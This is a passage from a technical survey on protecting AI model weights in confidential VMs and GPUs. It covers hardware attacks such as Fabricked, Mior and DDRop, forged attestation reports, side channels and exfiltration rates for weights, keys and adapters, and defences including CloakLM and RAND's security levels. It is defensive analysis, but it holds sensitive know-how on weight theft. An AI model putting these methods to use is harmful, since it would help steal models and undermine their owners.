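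When SEV-SNP starts, the PSP fills in the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. *Fabricked* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack in which a malicious BIOS leaves the Infinity Fabric settings unlocked, and the attacker changes them so that the PSP's writes never reach the table. SEV-SNP still reports a successful start (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). The hypervisor can then read and change the VM's memory.

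Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *Staleus*, changed how the PSP interacts with the CPU's caches, without altering the routes. Normally, the PSP checks whether a cache holds a newer copy of the data it is about to read. A hypervisor could turn this check off, so that the PSP used outdated data from main memory while the CPU's cores used the newer copy. Old cache contents could also overwrite data the PSP had just stored. Without measuring timing, Schlüter and Shinde used these effects of leftover cache state to change a VM's protected settings and turn on its debug mode, which let the host read and write its memory.

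*Mior* (2026) again interferes with the start of SEV-SNP, but sends the PSP's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The Hacker News reports that the team used a graphics card because they believe the PSP checks its writes by reading them back. The card could return the expected values while part of the real table stayed empty. The team then turned on debug mode in a confidential VM and read and changed its memory in all 1,000 attempts. The attack also worked with ciphertext hiding, an optional protection that stops the host from reading even the encrypted memory.

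| Attack | Access needed | AMD processors | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Hypervisor, with SMT on | Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Microcode in July and October 2025 |
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and BIOS | Shown on Zen 5 | Firmware for Zen 3 to Zen 5; advisory in April 2026 |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | Shown on Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Accepted as in scope; advisory issued |
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a PCIe device such as a graphics card | Shown on Zen 5; Zen 3 and Zen 4 may be affected | SEV firmware dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |

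None of these attacks requires opening the server. Mior needs a suitable card, but an attacker who runs the cloud may already have one installed. Until operators install AMD's microcode fix for StackWarp, they can prevent that attack by turning off SMT.

A host that can read the VM's memory is a far greater danger to model weights than a side channel, because it can take the decryption key and any unencrypted weights in that memory. Protecting the GPU separately does not help much, because the confidential VM has full control over its GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* concludes that any compromise of the VM also undermines the GPU's protection.

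AMD's fixes may not prevent further attacks, because the Infinity Fabric offers many other ways to misdirect the PSP. The ETH Zurich team considers Mior unrelated to Fabricked and to AMD's fix for it. A 2025 attack called RMPocalypse had also corrupted the Reverse Map Table during start-up. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* argues that the network's settings are spread across dozens of components, too many to test exhaustively. It concludes that vendors need to rethink such networks from the ground up. This conclusion comes from the team that discovered the attacks, but the series of successful attacks supports it.

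### DDRop and physical access

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on memory encryption that uses a small circuit board placed between the processor and a DDR5 memory module. The board drops selected writes, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. The parts cost $159, not counting research and labour, and installing the board takes minutes. After that, the attacker works entirely through software but also needs control of the hypervisor and BIOS.

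The attack succeeds because the memory encryption in TDX and SEV-SNP does not guarantee freshness. The processor can decrypt an old value correctly, but it cannot detect that a newer one should have replaced it. Checking freshness would require extra records for all of a server's memory, so vendors dropped the check to let encryption cover the large memories of cloud servers.

On Intel TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used stale data to access memory that the processor should have protected. They could turn on a VM's debug mode, with a 50 percent chance of success per attempt, read its memory and then restore the original settings. They could also make a malicious VM's attestation report describe a legitimate one. TDX has a stronger integrity mode that would prevent the debug attack but not the forged report. The researchers also report that DDRop can interfere with SEV-SNP VMs, but they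 demonstrated the debug and attestation results on TDX.

DDRop shows that confidential computing hardware does not detect all the forms of tampering it is commonly said to detect. Asad and Grunseid, for example, list replay, the return of old data to memory, among the forms it detects.

AMD and Intel place physical attacks of this kind outside their threat models, so DDRop, unlike Fabricked, did not violate a vendor guarantee. In 2025, researchers connected a device to the DDR5 memory bus and obtained encrypted data during operation. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same reason for not mitigating an attack by someone with access to the motherboard.

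The exclusion is reasonable for a customer who worries about remote intruders and trusts the provider's building and staff. It leaves a large gap for one who wants protection from the provider, whose technicians can open the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement. The price of the board also matters, and the exclusion would be easier to accept if physical attacks still needed bulky laboratory equipment that slows the memory down, as earlier DDR5 attacks did.

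NVIDIA's threat model goes further in one respect by including attackers who monitor or change data on the link between CPU and GPU. NVIDIA's large accelerators also have their memory inside the chip package, where nobody can insert a board like DDRop's. However, an attacker could still use DDRop on the CPU's memory to compromise the VM that controls the GPU.

### What an attestation report proves

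A valid signature on an SEV-SNP or TDX report shows that a genuine processor produced it. The report gives the firmware version and a measurement of the VM's software, a short fingerprint calculated when the VM starts. The key management service checks both.

The customer then also concludes that the approved software is running and that the host cannot interfere with it. This follows only if the approved firmware has no exploitable flaw, which the customer cannot confirm from a version number. Researchers told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, and AMD published its advisory in April 2026. Until the corrected firmware came out, a vulnerable server with the latest firmware could produce a genuine report that met every requirement a customer could set.

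A version number may also be misleading when the vendor has misjudged its own product, as AMD did with Zen 5 and Transient Scheduler Attacks. A current version shows only that the firmware contains a fix. Some fixes also need the guest's operating system to turn on a mitigation, and the firmware version doesn't show whether it has.

Customers have to trust a growing amount of firmware. According to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026), version 1.5 of Intel's TDX firmware has 34,862 more lines of code than version 1.0. Intel's reviews with Google and with Microsoft found several vulnerabilities in the two versions. Such reviews make the firmware safer but cannot show that no flaws remain.

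The measurement describes the VM as it starts, so it can also become outdated. Fabricked turned on debug mode after a VM had passed attestation. In DDRop, the attacker restores the VM's settings after reading its memory, and the VM's attestation status stays the same throughout.

Several of these attacks also falsify the attestation report. With Mior, the ETH Zurich team copied a harmless VM's measurement into a malicious VM. The PSP then signed a report describing the harmless software, according to The Hacker News. Fabricked and DDRop allow similar forgeries. A key service that accepts one of these false but genuinely signed reports would send the key directly to the attacker's VM, and the attacker could decrypt the weights without any leak from the real VM.

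Requiring a firmware version that includes the fix, as with Skyfall, still helps against known attacks on AMD, because the demonstrations forged the VM's measurement, not the firmware version. This check cannot stop DDRop, because AMD and Intel do not treat physical attacks as flaws to fix.

A second report from the GPU does not solve this problem. It can show that the GPU is genuine and in confidential mode, but an attacker could connect a genuine GPU to a malicious VM with a forged report. The customer would then receive two valid signatures and send the key to the malicious VM.

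### What outsiders could check on NVIDIA's GPUs

NVIDIA's protections are harder to assess because much of the system is secret. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, researchers at IBM and Ohio State University tried to find out how it works on the H100. They could study NVIDIA's open-source drivers, but most of the components for confidential computing are closed. They had to infer what these components do from NVIDIA's patents and from how the components communicate with the drivers.

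The researchers intercepted the start-up process, examined attestation reports and the certificates behind them, and counted how many of the GPU's control registers the host could still reach. They also tested how the system protects data on different routes between the CPU and GPU, and reported their security findings to NVIDIA.

The researchers could not observe the firmware inside the GPU, and how its security processors divide their work remained partly unclear. An NVIDIA talk said one processor sets up confidential mode and attestation, while the company's patents said another does. The researchers consider this uncertainty harmless because both processors are inside the trusted part of the GPU. But it shows how little outsiders can confirm about the code that has to prevent the host from accessing the weights.

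Their results also apply only to single-GPU use. Their server had eight H100s, but its confidential mode did not support using several together, so they tested one at a time. The largest models need several GPUs, so their data also has to cross the links between GPUs.

Asad and Grunseid tested eight newer Blackwell B200 GPUs on a server with TDX, where confidential mode also encrypts those links. With a suitable configuration, confidential mode slowed inference by only about 1 to 3 percent. They measured performance and state that they did not audit any security property, so their results are evidence that the system is practical but not that it is secure.

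Asad and Grunseid made two observations that bear on timing channels. Confidential mode deliberately disables the GPU's usual event timers and profiling tools, but they could still measure time with another clock register on the GPU. The restriction makes precise measurement less convenient but does not prevent it. They also found that programs which had shared a GPU could leave it in a state that slowed later runs until they rebooted the system. In one early test, this made a 2 percent slowdown look like 16 percent. They treated the effect as a source of measurement error and did not investigate whether it could reveal anything about the earlier programs.

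## How much leakage would expose weights, and which measures reduce it

The channels described so far carry anything from 20 bits to 4 MB a second. Whether one of them could expose a model depends on how much the attacker has to copy. A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each holds 1.12 trillion bits, or 140 GB. The time needed to leak it is

t = N × b / (R × h),

where N is the number of parameters, b is the number of bits per parameter, R is the channel's rate in bits a second, and h is the number of hosts leaking different parts at once.

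### How long a leak would take

| Target | Bits to send | Rate per host | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model, one host | 1.12 trillion | 2,000 bits/s | About 18 years |
| Whole model, one host | 1.12 trillion | 15,500 bits/s | 2.3 years |
| Whole model, 1,000 hosts | 1.12 trillion | 15,500 bits/s | 20 hours |
| Adapter with 40 million parameters | 640 million | 15,500 bits/s | 11.5 hours |
| 256-bit key | 256 | 20 bits/s | 13 seconds |

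The lowest rate, 20 bits a second, comes from the host-memory channel between separate GPUs. The Cortex-A9's unprotected instruction cache would carry 2,000 bits a second, at 4.0 bits per symbol and 500 symbols a second. The rate of 15,500 bits a second comes from the counters that MIG partitions share on NVIDIA's GH200. The three machines differ greatly, and none of the researchers sent a whole model through their channel.

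All these leak times assume that a Trojan in the serving program reads and encodes the secret, and that a receiver stays nearby throughout. Over 2.3 years, the provider would probably move the VM and the company would probably replace the model. With a thousand hosts, the attacker needs a receiver next to each copy, and each Trojan has to be assigned a part to send. Malicious code in the serving software would at least reach every host automatically.

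The transfer times also leave out error correction. At 15,500 bits a second, about 5 percent of the bits were wrong. If the errors were random, only 44 percent of the 16-bit weights (0.95¹⁶) would arrive intact, and one wrong bit in a weight's exponent can make it thousands of times too large. An ideal error-correcting code would leave about 11,000 useful bits a second, extending the transfer to 3.2 years. But a Trojan could round the weights to 4 bits before sending them, which would cut the original 2.3 years to about seven months.

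Some channels are much faster. The covert channel through another GPU's L2 cache, at 4 MB a second, could carry the whole 140 GB model in just under ten hours, but only between tenants whose GPUs share a link. Training Solo read kernel memory at up to 17 KB a second without a Trojan. At that rate, reading the model would take about three months, if the weights stayed in CPU memory and the attacker could reach them.

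Reading GPU memory directly is faster still. Jain and colleagues report that copying a 48 GB model over PCIe, the link between the CPU and GPU, takes about 45 seconds. Copying the 70-billion-parameter model at that speed, which is about 550,000 times the rate of the MIG counters, would take a little over two minutes. A company protecting a whole model should therefore worry about direct memory access before slow timing channels.

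### Adapters and keys

Many companies fine-tune a public model instead of training their own. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, point out that an attacker then needs only the weights that changed. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps each original weight matrix W and adds a correction:

W′ = W + BA.

Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67 million parameters. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they have 131,072 parameters. An adapter that corrects four such matrices in each of 80 layers has about 42 million parameters. The attacker can download the public model, so they only need to leak the adapter. With ideal error correction, this would take about 17 hours through the MIG counters.

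A key is smaller still, but it is useful only to an attacker who also has the encrypted weights, and the attacker can get the two in either order. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, in which a thief keeps the encrypted file until the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption. A company therefore has reason to guard the encrypted file as well as the key.

### Why dense multiplication hides weights

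A Trojan can send whatever it likes. An attacker without one depends on what the model's normal work reveals, and Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, give the usual reason why this should be very little: matrix multiplication reads the same addresses whatever the weights are. In

yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ,

the address of the weight Wᵢⱼ depends on its row i and column j, and not on its value. Two models with the same architecture but different weights produce the same list of addresses, so the list cannot reveal the weights.

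This argument is sound if the program reads every weight and the hardware reveals only addresses. Sparse models can break the first condition, because software may skip zero weights to save time. Suppose nine out of ten weights are zero, at random positions. Averaged over all weights, the positions then hold about 0.47 bits per weight, and the nonzero values hold 1.6 bits per weight (16 bits each for a tenth of the weights). An observer who saw every position would get less than a quarter of the total information, which would reveal something about the model's structure but none of the nonzero values.

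Mixture-of-experts models also read different weights for different tokens. If a layer uses 8 of its 128 experts for each token, about 1.4 trillion combinations are possible, so observing one selection can reveal up to 40 bits. These bits depend on the prompt and on the router, the small part of the layer that scores the experts. An attacker who knew the router's inputs could learn which experts scored higher than others and so narrow down the router's weights. The weights inside the experts, which make up most of the model, do not affect the selection in that layer, so observing routing mainly puts prompts at risk.

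The same is true of embedding lookups, in which the model fetches a row of numbers for each token. The address reveals the token but does not depend on the row's contents.

Activation functions are a more serious exception. A network applies these functions to the results of its multiplications, and some implementations take a different path for different ranges of input. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes how a malicious host can use the resulting memory accesses to recover weights and biases (constants that the network adds to its sums) from the first layer of a protected network. The principle is easiest to see for a neuron with one input x, one weight w and a bias b. The attacker varies x until the path changes. At that point, w·x + b equals a threshold t that the attacker knows from the public code. Two such points give

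w = (t₁ − t₂) / (x₁ − x₂),

and then b follows. Deeper layers are harder because the attacker cannot set their inputs directly. The paper compares its method with older attacks that only query a model, which need about 100 runs for each parameter of a simple classifier. A 70-billion-parameter model would need 7 trillion runs at that rate. Developers can prevent the leak by writing activation functions that take the same path for every input.

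Dense multiplication offers no protection when the hardware leaks data values, as in MDS and Transient Scheduler Attacks. The main obstacle is then the number of samples needed. An attacker who receives random samples will see many weights repeatedly before seeing them all, so collecting all N weights takes about N ln N samples on average, or about 25 samples per weight for 70 billion weights. The attacker also has to work out which weight each sample shows. Transient Scheduler Attacks avoid both problems by letting the attacker choose the address, but they apply only to weights that pass through the CPU's cache.

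### What HyperTheft and Hermes recovered

HyperTheft attacks neural networks in confidential VMs through their encrypted memory. AMD's SEV turns a value v at address a into

c = P(v ⊕ T(a)) ⊕ T(a),

where P is the encryption function, T(a) is a mask calculated from the address, and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. The same value at the same address always produces the same c. A host that can read the encrypted memory can therefore tell when a program writes the same value twice in a row, although it cannot read the value. The repeats come from the network's intermediate results, which depend on its weights.

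Yuan and colleagues trained another network to read the record of repeats from a single run and generate weights for a substitute model that does the same job as the victim. They did not try to recover the victim's actual weights. The attacker must control the host but does not need to query the victim or know its architecture.

The victim networks were small by current standards. They included image classifiers such as ResNet and VGG, a network that predicts share prices, and the attention layers of a Vision Transformer. When sorting everyday pictures into two categories, the ResNet victims were right 90 to 95 percent of the time and their substitutes 78 to 82 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With ten categories, a single substitute for each category gave 68 to 73 percent accuracy, and a vote among 21 raised this to 91 to 94 percent. Yuan and colleagues simulated the host's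 observations for most of the networks because the tool they needed did not run with the current SEV-SNP firmware.

The method would be hard to extend to language models because it needs a separate substitute for each possible answer, and a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. AMD's optional ciphertext hiding also stops the host from reading the encrypted memory through software.

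Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) recovered exact weights in *Hermes Attack*, but these weights crossed the PCIe bus unencrypted. They recorded the traffic between the CPU and GPU with a protocol analyser connected to the bus. Only 1 to 2 percent of the packets were useful. To interpret these packets, the researchers first used known models to work out NVIDIA's undocumented command formats, and matched the GPU's small programs to layer types.

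One attack reconstructed three image models (an MNIST digit classifier, VGG and ResNet) on three NVIDIA graphics cards, in 5 to 17 minutes each. The copies had exactly the same accuracy as the originals. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which customers get if a company sells them a device containing its model or installs the model on their server.

GPU confidential computing encrypts this traffic, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* says this makes such attacks harder. But Jain and colleagues write that most inference still runs without confidential computing. They also describe a newer attack, TunnelS, in which a host not involved in the inference uses a modified driver to copy GPU memory while the PCIe link is idle.

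### Power and radio measurements

Physical measurements can reveal weights even if the program always reads the same addresses, because a chip's power use depends on the data it processes. In correlation power analysis, the attacker guesses a weight and predicts, for many known inputs, how many bits in a partial sum will be 1 or will change. The guess whose predictions best match the measurements is probably right.

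Horvath and colleagues used this method to extract weights from Tensor Cores, the circuits that perform most matrix multiplication on modern NVIDIA GPUs. They held an electromagnetic probe next to the exposed silicon of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU module for devices such as robots, while it ran a two-layer network with 8-bit weights. In a separate exploratory test, they detected a language model's activity on an RTX 4090 graphics card from a metre away, through glass.

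Recovering a complete model this way is much harder. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements. An attack on AES needed fewer than ten measurement records. A working approximation of an eight-layer image network took 5,000, and an 11-layer VGG took 20,000. For a 21-layer ResNet, even 200,000 were not enough. The number of layers mattered much more than the number of weights. With realistic noise, the first layer alone required more than ten million records.

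Rounding can hide small differences between weights from an attacker. Near 8, neighbouring 16-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.0078 apart. If a partial sum is 8 and the input is 1, weights of 0.001 and 0.002 both leave the sum at 8, so no measurement of that sum can distinguish them. Weights in a network's deeper layers are also harder to recover because those layers vary less from input to input, which gives the attacker less to compare.

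Qaiss and colleagues also found that a useful approximation takes far fewer measurements than an exact copy. The errors in a reconstruction are often small and spread over many weights. Yuan and colleagues warn that as few as one to five wrong weights among 10 million can ruin a network, but that warning comes from earlier attacks that chose which weights to damage. An attacker who wants a working model may therefore accept many small errors, but still has to avoid large ones.

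### Which attacker each measure stops

| Measure | Attacker it stops | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated hosts | Other tenants on the same server | The host itself, and links or networks shared between servers | Unused capacity |
| SMT off | Code on a core's other thread | Leftover state and shared caches | Some processing speed |
| Separate cores | Code that would use the same core before or after | Last-level cache and memory controllers | Idle cores |
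| Power cycle between tenants | A later tenant who reads residual state | Tenants running at the same time | Restart time |
| Minimum firmware version | A host that uses flaws already fixed | Unknown flaws and physical attacks | Servers that lack the update |
| Short-lived keys | A thief who gets the key too late | Copies encrypted with the old key | Repeated encryption of the weights |
| Outbound traffic limits | A Trojan that copies the whole model over the network | Keys, adapters and timing channels | Monitoring and tighter capacity |
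| Memory-layout obfuscation | An outsider who copies GPU memory or bus traffic | The host that runs the model | Longer loading time |

A dedicated host gives the most protection against ordinary co-tenants, because no other customer's code is on the machine to spy or to receive data from a Trojan. Turning off SMT is then largely unnecessary against other customers, but not against a malicious host, which used SMT in the StackWarp attack. Dedicated hosts may add little expense for large models, which Jain and colleagues note normally occupy entire servers anyway. A company that serves many small models would lose more by giving up sharing.

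Where tenants have to share a server, giving each tenant its own cores is the cheaper option. This prevents leaks through state left inside a core, but tenants still contend for the last-level cache and memory. To address that, the operator would also need cache partitioning and separate memory controllers.

The share of time lost to power cycles depends on how often tenants change. If a power cycle took ten minutes, a server rented by the month would lose about 0.02 percent of its time, but one rented by the hour would lose a sixth. Power cycling is therefore practical for dedicated servers that rarely change tenants. It doesn't work for shared servers, because switching one off would interrupt every tenant.

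### Measures against a malicious host

A malicious host can skip any measure it is supposed to carry out itself, such as a flush or a power cycle. So the model's owner has to rely on confidential computing and on the key service's conditions for releasing the key, such as a minimum firmware version. If the owner raises the minimum as soon as a fix appears, servers still waiting for their maker's update cannot get the key. Raising it later keeps those servers in use but leaves the model exposed to a published attack.

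The owner also has to withdraw approval from old versions of its own software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack in which someone starts a retired version with a known flaw. Its attestation report is genuine, so a key service that still accepts this version will send it the key. The attacker then uses the flaw to access the model.

Reported slowdowns from confidential computing vary widely. Jain and colleagues cite earlier measurements of 10 to 20 percent. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured slowdowns of 30 to 40 percent with some unmodified serving software and 1 to 3 percent after careful configuration.

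Most of the difference comes from the commands the CPU sends to the GPU, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. A test program that sent about 181 commands per step took 2.4 times as long with protection as without it. When the program combined the commands into a single prepared sequence, the slowdown fell to 4 percent. The company may have an interest in reporting a low figure, but this explanation is specific enough for others to test.

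Confidential computing cannot stop a Trojan from giving data to a malicious host. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* explains that a confidential VM has to exchange data with disks and networks through a buffer outside its encrypted memory. The VM normally encrypts the data first, but a Trojan could write unencrypted weights into the buffer for the host to read. Resets and cache partitions would not prevent this, because the transfer does not need a timing channel.

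The defence is to keep the Trojan out of the approved software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that each party be able to inspect the source code and build the program independently. If the builds match, nobody added anything during the build. They also advise using as little third-party code as possible. These precautions take engineering time, and a careful attacker might still hide a flaw in code that looks harmless.

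### Limits on outbound traffic

If the host is honest, a Trojan has to send its data over the network or through a covert channel. A text model's normal output is small, so a network limit is useful. Suppose a server produces 1,000 tokens a second at about 4 bytes each, and the limit is 8 KB a second. A Trojan using the spare 4 KB a second would need about 405 days to send 140 GB. A thousand such servers could send it in under ten hours, so the operator has to monitor the combined traffic as well as each server's traffic.

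Such a limit does not protect small secrets. In the same example, a 40-million-parameter adapter would leak in under six hours and a key in a fraction of a second. The limit also does not apply to a co-tenant who receives data through a covert channel, because the co-tenant has their own network connection. Dedicated hosts exclude co-tenants, so the two measures work best together.

### What short-lived keys can do

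A new key protects only files encrypted with it. Changing the key doesn't help if an attacker already has both the old encrypted file and the old key. It does help if the attacker has learned the old key but reaches the storage only after the company has re-encrypted the file with the new key and deleted the old copy.

If a program erases its key after loading the model, a side-channel attacker has only that short period to find it. VMScape needed 772 seconds to extract a disk key, most of it spent searching, so erasing the key after a minute would probably have stopped that attack. Erasing the key doesn't stop a Trojan, which can keep a copy and send it later.

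Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key service. For especially sensitive models, the company can keep the service offline and connect it only when a server has to load the weights. The loading program can still get the key, but an intruder has fewer chances to request it unnoticed. They also advise against using one key for too many copies of a model. Separate keys make it less likely that a stolen key decrypts the copy an attacker has, although every copy contains the same weights.

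### Hiding the weights' layout in memory

CloakLM, a defence by Jain and colleagues, makes stolen memory harder to interpret by breaking up the regular blocks in which serving software stores a model. It loads the layers in random order, scatters their 2 MB memory pages across the GPU, and fills the PCIe link with meaningless traffic. The program can still find the right data through the GPU's page tables.

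The researchers tested CloakLM with an attack based on TunnelS. The attacker knew the model's architecture and one correct input-output pair, and reordered the memory blocks until the model gave the correct output. The attack reconstructed models of up to 11 GB in about eight hours without CloakLM, but failed within the same time on models as small as 64 MB when CloakLM was used. Because of the extra PCIe traffic, copying 48 GB also took more than eight minutes instead of 45 seconds.

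In a second test, the researchers imitated Hermes in software instead of using a bus analyser. Changing the layer order of a small two-class network reduced the copy's accuracy from about 90 percent to about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing.

The measured overhead was low. Loading took 9.1 seconds longer for a model with 8 billion parameters and 35.5 seconds longer for one with 30 billion. Scattering the pages took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. The models answered requests with no measurable slowdown unless the system scattered the pages very often.

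However, the weights themselves remain unencrypted, and CloakLM hides only their order. The 70-billion-parameter model fills about 67,000 pages of 2 MB. The number of bits needed to describe their order is

log₂(67,000!) ≈ 1 million,

compared with 1.12 trillion for the weights. An attacker who had copied the GPU's memory could therefore get the missing information from a Trojan in about a minute at 15,500 bits a second. A cleverer reconstruction might not need it. If the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, its pages should closely resemble the public pages, and the attacker could match them. The tests did not include such an attack.

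Other attempts to hide weights have had similar weaknesses. Some systems keep only part of a model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area such as a confidential VM, and send disguised weights to an ordinary GPU. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) attributes this approach's popularity to the limited availability of confidential hardware and the difficulty of securing accelerators. *Game of Arrows* (2025) found that existing lightweight disguises share a weakness related to the direction of the weights. For example, multiplying a row of weights by a secret number changes its length but not its direction, so an attacker with a similar public model could still recognise the row.

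Jain and colleagues aim to make theft harder and do not claim to make it impossible. They assume the serving host is trustworthy. CloakLM is a lightweight addition for a company that trusts its own server but not its neighbours or the cables. It cannot replace confidential computing, because a malicious host could read the page tables and put the weights back in order.

### RAND's security levels

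*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US research organisation RAND, defines five security levels for weights. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the top two, SL4 and SL5, are for systems that must withstand attackers ranging from state-sponsored groups to the most capable nation-states. RAND recommends these levels for models whose capabilities would make them dangerous if stolen.

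For both levels, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing where it is available, with three conditions. The protected environment must resist physical attacks, the key for the weights must be generated and kept inside it, and the code must be specified in advance, audited and signed. For SL5, RAND also recommends a team of experts who search for unknown flaws in the components that protect the weights.

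Pattern Labs and Anthropic agree about auditing code but discuss three places for the key service. The cloud provider's service is the most convenient, but an intruder with the company's administrator account could give themselves access by editing one policy. A service on the company's own machine avoids that, but the company has to build it securely and check attestation reports correctly. Only the third, a key service inside the protected environment, meets RAND's condition. It is hard to build because some of these environments have no permanent storage, so the service may have to run continuously and hold its key in encrypted memory.

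RAND's choice to keep the key inside a confidential VM at all times removes the administrator and the network as ways to reach it, but relies more on the hardware. Any attack that can read the VM's memory, as Fabricked and Mior could before AMD's fixes, can reach the key. A separate key service can refuse requests from servers with outdated firmware, keep a log and go offline between uses. Which option is better depends on whether the company thinks a stolen administrator account or a processor flaw is more likely.

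The condition on physical attacks is the hardest to meet with current servers, because AMD and Intel exclude them from their guarantees and DDRop showed how cheap they can be. A company aiming for SL4 on these processors would have to compensate with guarded buildings, supervised maintenance and checks on delivered hardware.

RAND's levels also cover more of a model's life. Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their design to inference, but note that a model at SL4 or above may need protection from the start of training, even from its owner's staff. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential training on eight GPUs was 10 to 13 percent slower, which they attribute entirely to encrypted traffic between the GPUs. Their tests used models of 41 and about 43 billion parameters on one server. They did not measure training across several servers, where data also travels over a wider network.
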